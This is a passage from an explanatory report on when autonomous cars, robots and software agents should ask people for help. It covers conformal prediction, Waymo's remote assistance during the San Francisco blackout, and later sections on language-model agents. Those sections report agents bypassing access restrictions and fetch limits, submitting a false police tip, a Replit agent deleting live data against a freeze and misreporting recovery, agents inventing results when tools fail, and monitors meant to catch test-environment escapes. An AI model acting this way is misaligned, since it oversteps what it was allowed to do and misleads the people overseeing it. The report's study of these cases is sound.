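The harm from a mistake also depends on whether anyone can undo it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant that weighs the value of asking against the value of acting, allowing for the chance that the user will correct it afterwards. On the ADAPT test, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. An assistant trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 per cent better than an assistant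 that always asked. *Act or Clarify* (2026) similarly models people's choice between acting and asking, using the regret they expect from acting too soon. A taxi about to enter floodwater can't count on a later correction, so it should ask more readily than an assistant choosing which mug to fetch.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Applying the rule requires knowing how often the software would be wrong, and the software's stated confidence is a poor guide to that. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold by checking a model's confidence against examples with known answers. One of the paper's robots is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. Microwaving the metal one could start a fire.

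The method works as follows:

1. The researchers collect N example scenarios and label the right action in each. For each example, they compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the language model gave to the right action.
2. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here ε is the failure rate that the user will accept. Call this score q.
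3. In a new scenario, the language model proposes four actions. The software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability.
4. The software keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot asks a person to choose.

With 19 examples and an accepted failure rate of 10 per cent, q is the 18th lowest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. When the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains, and the robot uses it without asking.

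The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It has an 18/20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the robot keeps the right action among its options. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each example by the step at which the model gave the right action its lowest probability, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

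In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75 per cent. It succeeded in 74 per cent of 50 trials, compared with 38 per cent when it never asked for help, but it needed help at 58 per cent of steps and in 92 per cent of trials. A simpler method, which added options until their total probability reached a set level, succeeded about as often but needed help at 72 per cent of steps.

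Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen planner with a weaker language model, GPT-3.5. The planner still reached its target success rate of 85 per cent, but it needed help in 86 per cent of scenarios instead of 67. The threshold controls the failure rate, however many questions that requires. Because the threshold does not account for c or T, it suits a robot with a patient person beside it better than a fleet that shares a few assistants.

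The guarantee has other limits. It covers only the choice of action. The kitchen robot chose correctly 87 per cent of the time but completed only 76 per cent of its tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the robot asked in 67 per cent of scenarios and the person got 5 per cent of the answers wrong, a guarantee of 85 per cent would fall to about 82 per cent. Finally, it assumes that new scenarios resemble the examples, which is least likely in an emergency.

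Ren and colleagues assumed that the text given to the language model described every object correctly. A successor, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), applies conformal prediction to a model that works with images as well as text. The robot samples several possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words, and the model judges which results suit the task. Conformal prediction then determines how many movements to keep considering. The guarantee still depends on having examples that resemble the new task.

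### What remote assistants control

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people remotely assist their vehicles. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, replied that its remote assistants can only give information or advice. The lorry acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, it should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

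Waymo's letter to the senator describes a similar arrangement. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a question, such as whether a road is closed, and the next available assistant with the right training answers it. Assistants may also suggest a path around an obstacle, but the car can reject the advice. The car resolves most of its questions before anyone answers. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but at the time of the letter it had never used it outside training.

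Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them go beyond remote assistance and drive a car remotely as a last resort. They may take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may not drive it faster than 10 mph.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That is enough only if few cars need help at once. Outsiders can't check how close these assistants are to being overloaded, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

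The senator's report also criticises the connection delay, which for Waymo is typically 150 milliseconds each way to its US centres and 250 to the Philippines. This delay would matter a lot in remote driving, since a car at 40 mph travels 4.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. It matters much less for a stationary car waiting for a yes or no, because the question can spend thousands of times longer in the queue.

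### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns to go. In some cases, a car would also ask remote assistance to confirm that it could proceed, and wait for the answer.

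The company's account is in Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. A backlog built up, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for answers. Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's driverless taxi services. The city responded through *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written by its transport agency, the SFMTA, together with the police, fire and emergency departments. Their two accounts give this sequence:

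| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals | Waymo |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power | Waymo |
| 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above normal and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a stationary Waymo car on the way | SFMTA |
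| 17:28 | City staff first call Waymo to have that car moved | SFMTA |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers call about another car, which is blocking a fire crew | SFMTA |
| 17:55 | City staff call again about the ambulance; Waymo suspends its service | SFMTA, Waymo |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the most reports of stranded cars | SFMTA |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, according to the city. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. At a hearing in March 2026, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted that with the 30 seconds a new state law requires, The Voice of San Francisco reports. The city also counted seven incidents in which stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, including one that delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes.

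Waymo logged 1,593 stops in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Each lasted at least two minutes and, under the commission's definition, left the car unable to proceed without outside help. Only 829 Waymo cars entered the area, so many must have stopped more than once, although the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalling. Waymo adds that not all the stops happened at dark signals, and that some cars were stuck in ordinary congestion or behind other vehicles.

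More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve the car, which fits the remaining 4 per cent. Some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city documented at least four such incidents. Neither total measures how long cars blocked the road, and Waymo declined to disclose that at the hearing.

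The hotline had failed before the outage, although Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge" and its size was unusual. One afternoon in June 2025, according to SFMTA, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, until the mayor texted Waymo.

### Thirty questions a minute

A queue can grow quickly even when the extra demand per car is modest. Suppose 20 assistants each need one minute per question, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary evening, 800 cars each ask a question every 80 minutes, or 10 questions a minute in total, and most cars get an answer at once. Then the lights fail and each car asks every 27 minutes, or about 30 questions a minute in total. The assistants now fall behind by about 10 questions every minute. After half an hour, about 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait about 300/20 = 15 minutes.

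Even if the rate drops back to 10 a minute, the assistants need another half-hour to clear the backlog. This delay may help explain why the city received most reports after Waymo had suspended its service, although cars returning to their depots also had to cross dark junctions.

The queue changes whether a car should ask. With a 15-minute wait, asking is worse than acting alone in the earlier example, with a total of 1 + 1 + 15 = 17 against 5. The queue reaches 60 cars in only 6 minutes, and the wait then passes the 3-minute limit. After that, a newly arrived car should decide for itself at the junction, but under a fixed threshold chosen when answers came within seconds, it joins the back of the queue instead.

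Even a car that accounts for its own wait will ask too often. Each question uses 3 seconds of the team's capacity, so every car that joins the queue behind it waits 3 seconds longer. If 600 more cars join before the backlog clears, one needless question adds half an hour to their combined wait. The cars also block one another. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that freeing a group of stuck cars may require answering some before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. He also suspects that companies have poor methods for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many.

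Koopman, who analysed the Cruise collision, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout was an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo said at the hearing that it kept operating because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the electricity company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. An earlier suspension would have helped, but the software also contributed to the problem by making the cars wait for an answer however long that took. Waymo's cars can pull over when they lose their connection to remote assistance. During the blackout, the connection apparently worked but the answers were late, so that fallback may never have started.

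Smith makes a related point about classification. The industry's standard puts a system at level 4 if it can reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If a car simply waits in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs at level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over.

A company can respond to a surge by calling in more staff or offering fewer cars. Zoox, another driverless-taxi company, tracks how busy its assistants are and told Senator Markey that it does one or the other when necessary. Hiring enough people for the worst day is expensive, though, and most of them would have little to do on other days. Asking assistants to hurry can lead to more mistakes. If the 20 assistants cut each answer to 40 seconds, they could handle all 30 questions a minute. But if their error rate then rose from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50, L_person would be 10, and the cars would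 do better to decide for themselves.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions. An alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a region as having a blackout. Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, said cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This makes sense because the cars were all asking much the same question. If knowing about a blackout cuts a car's chance of a mistake from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, L_alone falls to 0.5 and even an instant answer isn't worth asking for.

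A message about the whole region is less suitable where junctions differ. During the outage, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, so treating every dark signal as a four-way stop would have been wrong. The car still has to recognise an officer at the junction, and ask a person if it is unsure.

### When the person is wrong

Three weeks after the blackout, a Waymo car in Austin sent a sensible question to a person and got the wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote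 assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

The car was right to stop, and it would have obeyed the law by staying there until the bus retracted its arms. The earlier school-bus recall concerned cars that wrongly prioritized getting out of the way. This car moved off after a person told it that the reason for stopping didn't exist.

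Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles reject dangerous advice. The criticism is fair for this kind of question. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there, but when it asks what it is looking at, its own evidence is unclear, so it is more likely to accept the reply. The office also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence was to blame. Neither seems likely, since the bus still had its arms out when the car passed and the assistant was in Michigan. The NTSB has not yet established why the assistant answered "No". Several other drivers were also passing the bus, which may have made it look as if traffic was free to go.

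Software can guard against such errors by weighing an answer against what it already believes. Suppose the car is 90 per cent sure that the bus has its signals on, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

That is much too high for driving past children. The car should wait or ask a second assistant. A second, independent "No" would lower the probability to about 0.4 per cent, but two people looking at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake. As with an officer's signals, the car should need stronger evidence to go than to stay.

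Job conditions also affect how carefully people answer. According to its letter, Waymo assesses its assistants on correctness and handling time, and withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake. Measuring handling time keeps the queue short, but it also gives people a reason to answer before they have looked carefully. A yes-or-no question makes a hasty answer easier, since the assistant doesn't have to describe the scene. If the car had asked what was on the side of the bus, a careless answer would have been easier to catch.

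### Perseverance

NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars would spend far too long waiting if it asked a person about every obstacle. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel each way, depending on the planets' positions, and controllers usually send instructions only once per Martian day. Even if they replied immediately and the round trip took 20 minutes, asking about 30 rocks it was unsure how to pass would mean waiting 10 hours.

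The Perseverance rover decides for itself how to get round most obstacles. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, report that it drove 17.7 km in its first Martian year (nearly two Earth years). Its navigation software assessed the terrain for 88 per cent of that distance. It drove up to 699.9 metres without a person reviewing its progress.

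People still choose the rover's destination and mark areas it must not enter. They do this before the drive, when they have hours to study the images and there is no queue. If the software finds no safe path, the rover stops until its controllers have looked at the problem. In the rule for asking, T is very large but w is small, because a stationary rover loses time without holding anyone up. For a taxi at a dark junction, T is normally a few seconds, but each minute of waiting can delay an ambulance.

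## What do software agents do when their way is blocked?

A program that edits files or sends emails can usually stop as safely as the Perseverance rover, because neither has traffic behind it. Many such programs now use a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some of these programs have recently carried on when they should have stopped. In tests, others that could not do the work reported invented results.

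### How a language-model agent works

Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up March's sales and email the total to the finance team. The model receives the request with a list of tools, here a database and an email account, and then repeats three steps:

1. The model writes a tool call, a short text that names a tool and what it should do.
2. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result, or an error message, to the text.
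3. The model reads everything so far and writes either another tool call or a final answer.

A language model agent's plan is part of the text the model reads, so the model can revise it after any result. If a database doesn't respond, the agent may look for the figures it needs in a spreadsheet, even if nobody listed that as an option. A route planner, by contrast, can choose only among the roads on its map. The robot Shakey's monitoring program compared the world with an explicit list of the facts that the rest of its plan depended on, but a language model's judgment that its plan still works is more predicted text, and it may be wrong.

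The agent's way can be blocked in several forms:

| Block | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| A failed tool | The database does not answer | Try again, or use an equivalent source |
| Missing data | The last week of March is absent | Look elsewhere, then report the gap |
| A refused permission | The database rejects the agent's account | Report it and ask |
| An instruction not to proceed | "Don't send it until Maria has checked it" | Wait for Maria |

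Failed tools and missing data are usually faults that their owner didn't intend and would normally be glad for the agent to work around. An instruction not to proceed is an intentional limit. The difference is like that between an obstruction on a road and a road closure.

When a database refuses an agent permission, the account's password may have expired, or someone may have decided that the agent should not see the sales figures. The error message can be the same in both cases. Even if an expired password is more likely, the agent shouldn't use a colleague's password. Only the database's owner can say which explanation is right, and asking takes little effort.

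### Why rewarding completion blurs the two

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning on tasks that software can grade. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and that trying another way when blocked succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Trying then earns 0.7 points on average, while stopping earns none. The agent therefore learns to keep trying, whether the block is a fault or a limit.

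Giving points for stopping doesn't solve this by itself. If stopping earns 0.8 points, the agent learns to stop at limits, but it also stops at faults, where it could have finished 70 per cent of the tasks. If stopping earns 0.6, it tries to get past both. No single value works, so the grader has to distinguish limits from faults. A penalty for crossing limits requires the same distinction, and the grader must also detect the crossing. If it detects only one in ten, the penalty has to be more than 7 points for stopping to score better on average than crossing.

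*Bench2Robust* (2026) adds tool failures to existing tests of agents, including some that make the task impossible to finish. Its main measure of success covers only tasks that the agent can still finish, because the existing graders give no credit for stopping correctly and rewarding it could teach agents to stop too early. That is a reasonable choice for measuring recovery, but a high score doesn't show whether the agent respects limits.

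There is some evidence that the pressure to finish affects real models. In a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the AI company Anthropic described a "willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks", but did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

Rewards for finishing a task may not be the only cause, though. On its alignment blog, Anthropic examined why models of the Claude 4 generation had misbehaved in a test of agents. It considered whether other parts of their training had taught them bad habits, but concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible. The vast majority of that training consisted of conversations in which the model used no tools. A model can learn to refuse harmful requests in a chat and still have had almost no practice at respecting access restrictions while acting as an agent.

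### Recovering from failed tools

Agents also often handle plain faults badly. In a controlled test environment, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents recovered correctly in 19 to 68 per cent of cases. Some repeated a call that could not work, and some drifted away from the original task. In 6 to 26 per cent of the runs with a fault, the agent confidently gave an answer it had made up. If one task in ten meets a fault, a company that runs 1,000 tasks would receive between 6 and 26 invented results, none of them labelled as invented.

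The figures for invented answers are fairly reliable because the experimenters compared each answer with the truth. Two language models that graded the same runs this way agreed almost perfectly (0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Agreement fell to 0.58 when the graders had to classify the agents' behaviour instead.

Software agents often fail because they don't work out what has gone wrong. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) compared how agents performed on 200 tasks with faulty tools, with and without a brief explanation of the fault. The explanation turned most failures into successes, so most of the tasks were still possible.

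Tools could supply that explanation themselves. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes monitors that attach a note to a failed result, stating what went wrong and which other tools are available. On ToolMaze, a test with both temporary and permanent failures, the notes raised the success rate across four models from 10.9 to 28.1 per cent, though agents still failed more than two-thirds of the tasks. In October 2026 the same researchers looked at common programs for running language models and passing their messages on. They found none that rewrites or annotates failed tool results, so the agent sees the tool's original message.

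General advice is less useful than a specific explanation. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents read and edit files and issues in an isolated copy of GitLab, a system programmers use to manage their work. He made tools fail, then checked the files and issues as well as the agent's final message. Across 1,944 planned runs, he compared advice on recovery with a neutral reminder. The advice lowered the success rate by 8.33 percentage points in one comparison, left it unchanged in another and raised it by 1.06 points in a third. Missing results make the last two comparisons inconclusive.

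In a later study, agents given a revised set of instructions reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 of 192 for agents given neutral feedback. In other experiments with the revised instructions, GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, improved, while OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Claude were already completing every task that could still be completed. Gupta's tasks were simple in that the prompt contained the text the agent had to write. Still, the result suggests that stronger models need less help with ordinary faults.

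*ToolMisuseBench* (2026) compares kinds of failure. Its simple test agents finished about half of the tasks in which a tool took too long to respond. Even with more attempts, they finished none in which a tool refused authorization or kept rejecting calls because there had been too many. When a tool's interface changed, the agents that tried to repair their calls recovered some tasks but also broke more of the rules they were given.

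If agents score zero after being refused authorization, they may have been unable to find another way to finish the task, or they may have been right to leave it unfinished. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks can't distinguish these cases, and it would give its best score to an agent that bypassed the refusal.

Some tests of recovery also don't show how often agents fail. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticises tests that check only whether repeated runs pick out the same best action. Suppose action A succeeds 90 per cent of the time and action B 80 per cent. If an agent tries each once, A alone succeeds in 18 per cent of cases, B alone in 8 per cent, and they tie in 74 per cent. The percentages are the same if A succeeds 20 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent. The test's results therefore look equally stable in both cases, although the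 agent rarely recovers in the second.

### Claude on other people's websites

The clearest public record of agents meeting limits is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. The company had been reviewing transcripts since July. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), the company began with cybersecurity tests in which Claude should have had no internet access, then added runs in which it could have reached the internet, including tests that deliberately allowed access. It first looked for incidents as serious as those it had disclosed in July and September, found none, and then looked for milder cases.

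Anthropic sorted these cases into four groups: Claude ran commands on a server it should have left alone, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the forms were on the websites of US federal, state or local agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

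The best-known case is different because no restriction blocked the agent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which claimed that the writer had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

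Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Someone writing such a list could easily fail to anticipate a murder tip. The case also resembles the invented answers in tests of failing tools. The form had fields for information the model didn't have, and the model made some up, but in this case the invented text went to the police.

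In another case, Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

Anthropic assessed the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal and considered them much less serious than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. Philadelphia police had marked the false homicide tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than 11 weeks after the event.

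Both judgments are defensible. A single false tip did little harm, largely because someone else's spam filter caught it. The report doesn't show how common such actions are because, as Rijo points out, it gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed.

Anthropic notified the agencies and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The new monitoring blocked every case in the report. Blocking them is a minimum requirement, because the developers knew about those cases, and the next model may encounter a form or restriction unlike any of them.

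### A shelved model and a deleted database

Eleven days before Anthropic's report, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people had expected a major improvement in how well it handled tasks without human help. Greater independence would make such behavior riskier, because the longer an agent can work alone, the more it can do before anyone notices that it has left its task.

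An agent that puts fixing a problem ahead of obeying a restriction can do damage. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to the account he published at the time, the agent got empty results from a database, ran commands without asking, and deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to.

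The agent wrote that it had "panicked" at the empty results. That is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain itself predicts a plausible explanation and has no log of its reasons. The sequence of events is more informative. An empty result may be a fault or may be correct, and the agent could have read the database again without harm. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and the agent's account still had permission to delete everything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

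### What the remedies cost

Separating the databases is an example of narrow permissions, where the agent's account can do only what the task requires. The sales agent could only read the March figures and email the finance team. This protects the data even if the model misreads its instructions, much as a simple backup controller protects a car whose main software nobody has proved safe.

Narrow permissions require somebody to predict what the task will need. If a few March sales are in the February table, the agent with narrow permissions gets a refusal where an agent with full access would have finished. Each refusal is another block that an agent trained to finish tasks may try to get around, so narrow permissions work best when the agent can easily request more. They also apply only to systems that the agent's owner controls. Nothing in Anthropic's own accounts could have made the police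 website reject a false tip, though taking away Claude's internet access could have kept Claude from submitting one.

Requiring confirmation before irreversible steps leaves more to the agent. The rule for asking favors it, since the possible loss is large and a waiting program usually holds nobody up. The difficulty is how often the agent asks. Suppose it takes 200 actions a day, four of them irreversible, and each confirmation takes 10 seconds. Confirming everything takes 33 minutes a day, while confirming only the four takes 40 seconds. TechStory reports that people who have to approve every command of a programming agent develop "click fatigue" and routinely approve commands without reading them. Waymo's assistants also got too many questions during the blackout, but their problem was that they couldn't answer in time.

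So it matters that the agent asks rarely, and that its question states the consequence. "Delete 1,200 customer records?" gives a person more information than "Allow this action?" Someone must also decide which actions are irreversible, and that depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file, for example, is harmless if there is a backup. Where possible, it is better for engineers to make the action reversible, for instance by keeping deleted records for 30 days. This takes some storage, but the agent no longer has to ask. Engineers can't do the same for an email or a tip to the police, because nobody can take those back once they are sent.

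Developers can also train agents to stop and report. *PALADIN* (2025) notes that ordinary training rarely includes tools that fail, so agents get stuck or claim success when one does. It trains them on examples of recovery instead. The same approach could include examples where the agent should end by reporting that it can't continue, if someone labels them correctly. Anthropic's models have improved in this area. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's tests, reports that in coding tasks that began from text supplied by the testers, the rate of destructive actions was 18 to 25 per cent for Mythos Preview, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Those conditions were meant to be difficult, so the rates in normal use should be far lower, but they are still too high to give the model a live database with no backup.

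A second model can monitor the agent. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a monitor checked the agent's work against the actual output of its tools and told it what to correct. With the monitor, the agent recovered correctly more often and invented fewer answers. Anthropic uses a stricter monitor for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. This classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

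Ending the task wastes work if the alarm is false, and false alarms are more likely in long tasks. If a monitor wrongly stops 1 per cent of harmless actions, a task of 100 harmless actions has only a 37 per cent chance of finishing (0.99¹⁰⁰). For 95 per cent of such tasks to finish, the monitor must wrongly stop no more than one harmless action in 2,000. An overcautious agent has the same problem. People who have to restart it twice a day may well turn the caution off, or give the agent broader permissions so that it stops interrupting them.

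### How far the comparison with vehicles holds

Like Waymo's cars on closed freeways, a software agent may fail to recognise a limit, or recognise it and give more weight to finishing the task. Better descriptions of errors help only with the first fault. Anthropic saw the second in its assessment of the earlier cybersecurity incidents, when it changed a transcript to include stronger signs that the setting was real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged that real harm was now more likely but still went ahead.

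The comparison with cars is weaker when it comes to stopping. A car has to find somewhere safe to stop within seconds, while a program can normally stop where it is. Exceptions include an agent that has moved only half of a company's records to a new system. Engineers have long been able to avoid many such cases by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, which is impossible with a lane change. Software agents can also practise on a copy of a database before changing the real one.

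In other ways, software is the harder case. A car can only steer, brake and accelerate, so its designers can check every movement against a rule, but a language-model agent can write a new program in the middle of a task, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do. Roads have standard signs for closures, while the limits on an agent may be in an email, a web page's terms of use or a sentence early in a long conversation. False reports are also harder to catch. A taxi passenger can see that the car has stopped at a closed bridge and not at the airport, but a manager who receives a total for March has to open the database to find out whether the agent ever opened it.

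## How are these decisions tested and regulated?

Before self-driving taxis carry the public, developers and regulators need some idea of how often the cars will do things like drive into a closed lane. One trip reveals almost nothing about that rate, so developers test the software in simulators, on closed courses and on public roads. They then have to argue from the results that the car is safe enough.

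### Simulators, closed courses and roads

Engineers use simulators to test how driving software handles road closures. They describe a scene, such as a freeway lane closed off by a row of cones, and then vary it. They might change the spacing of the cones, the light, the speed of the traffic, or whether a lorry hides the sign. Six features with five settings each give 5⁶ = 15,625 versions. The simulator runs the software through each version and records whether the car enters the closed lane, brakes too hard or hits something. Engineers can repeat all the tests whenever the software changes.

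A simulator can also recreate events that are too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver at a time with its own software. Waymo reported that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the sequence, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

Simulation tests only the conditions that engineers think to vary. For example, a simulator that varies only the arrangement of cones would not reproduce the California traffic break, in which patrol cars closed a freeway without cones. If the simulator gives the planner a correct list of objects, it tests the car's priorities but not its ability to recognise a closure.

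On a closed course, the car uses its real sensors to detect real cones. Each run takes time to set up, so engineers can't test thousands of versions this way, but they can use the runs to check the simulator. If the car detects the cones at 60 metres on the track but at 80 in the simulation, the simulator overestimates how well the car detects them. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to test its cars in controlled conditions that imitate their operational design domain as closely as practicable before testing them on public roads.

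Driving on public roads exposes autonomous cars to situations nobody anticipated. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep encountering new ones as the fleet expands. But any particular rare situation takes a very long time to occur often enough to measure.

### The rule of three

Suppose a company wants to show that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the probability of meeting n closures without an error would be

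(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

For 95 per cent confidence, n must be large enough to bring this down to 5 per cent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

The cars therefore need to handle about 30,000 closures without an error. Because ln(0.05) is almost −3, the number needed for any small error rate p is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the cars make one error, they need about 47,000 closures, and if they make two, about 63,000.

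A car must be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A car that makes one error in 30,000 closures on average will get through 30,000 without an error only 37 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it must average about one error in 285,000.

The calculation also assumes that the test closures resemble those the car will meet later and that errors are independent, so driving past the same closed ramp 30,000 times would prove little. Strictly, the count starts again with every software update, although a company can argue that most of the old evidence still applies after a small change.

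Waymo resumed public freeway rides 34 days after its cars began returning to freeways in June 2026. The fleet would have had to encounter almost 900 closures a day to reach 30,000 in that time, so companies can't rely on road miles alone to test how their cars respond to closures.

### The safety case

A safety case combines the different kinds of evidence. The California DMV defines it as the manufacturer's structured argument, with supporting evidence, that its engineering has kept the system from posing an unreasonable risk. For closures, part of one might look like this:

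| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The map includes planned closures before the car sets off | Comparison with road authorities' records | A crew that starts early |
| The car recognises closures missing from the map | Simulation, track tests, road data | A closure without cones or signs |
| The car stays out once it recognises a closure | Simulation with other hazards nearby | A penalty for entering that is too low |
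| A car that enters by mistake notices and leaves | Track tests, drills with remote assistants | A queue for assistance |

Splitting the argument like this reduces the amount of testing. Suppose records show that the map includes 90 per cent of closures. To keep wrong entries below 1 in 10,000 overall, the car must miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the unmapped closures. The company can show this by testing about 3,000 unmapped closures instead of 30,000 closures of any kind. But the unmapped closures may well be the strangest ones, such as a crew clearing debris behind two police cars. If the company tests recognition on ordinary work zones, the miss rate it measures doesn't apply to unmapped closures, and multiplying the two figures gives a false result.

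An autonomous vehicle company writes its own safety case, the documented argument that its vehicles are safe, so how far the case can be trusted depends largely on who checks it. A good reviewer looks for claims that nobody has tested. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles may consult outside experts when it reviews one of these cases.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Once cars are in service, the company can check its safety case against their crash record. Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas.

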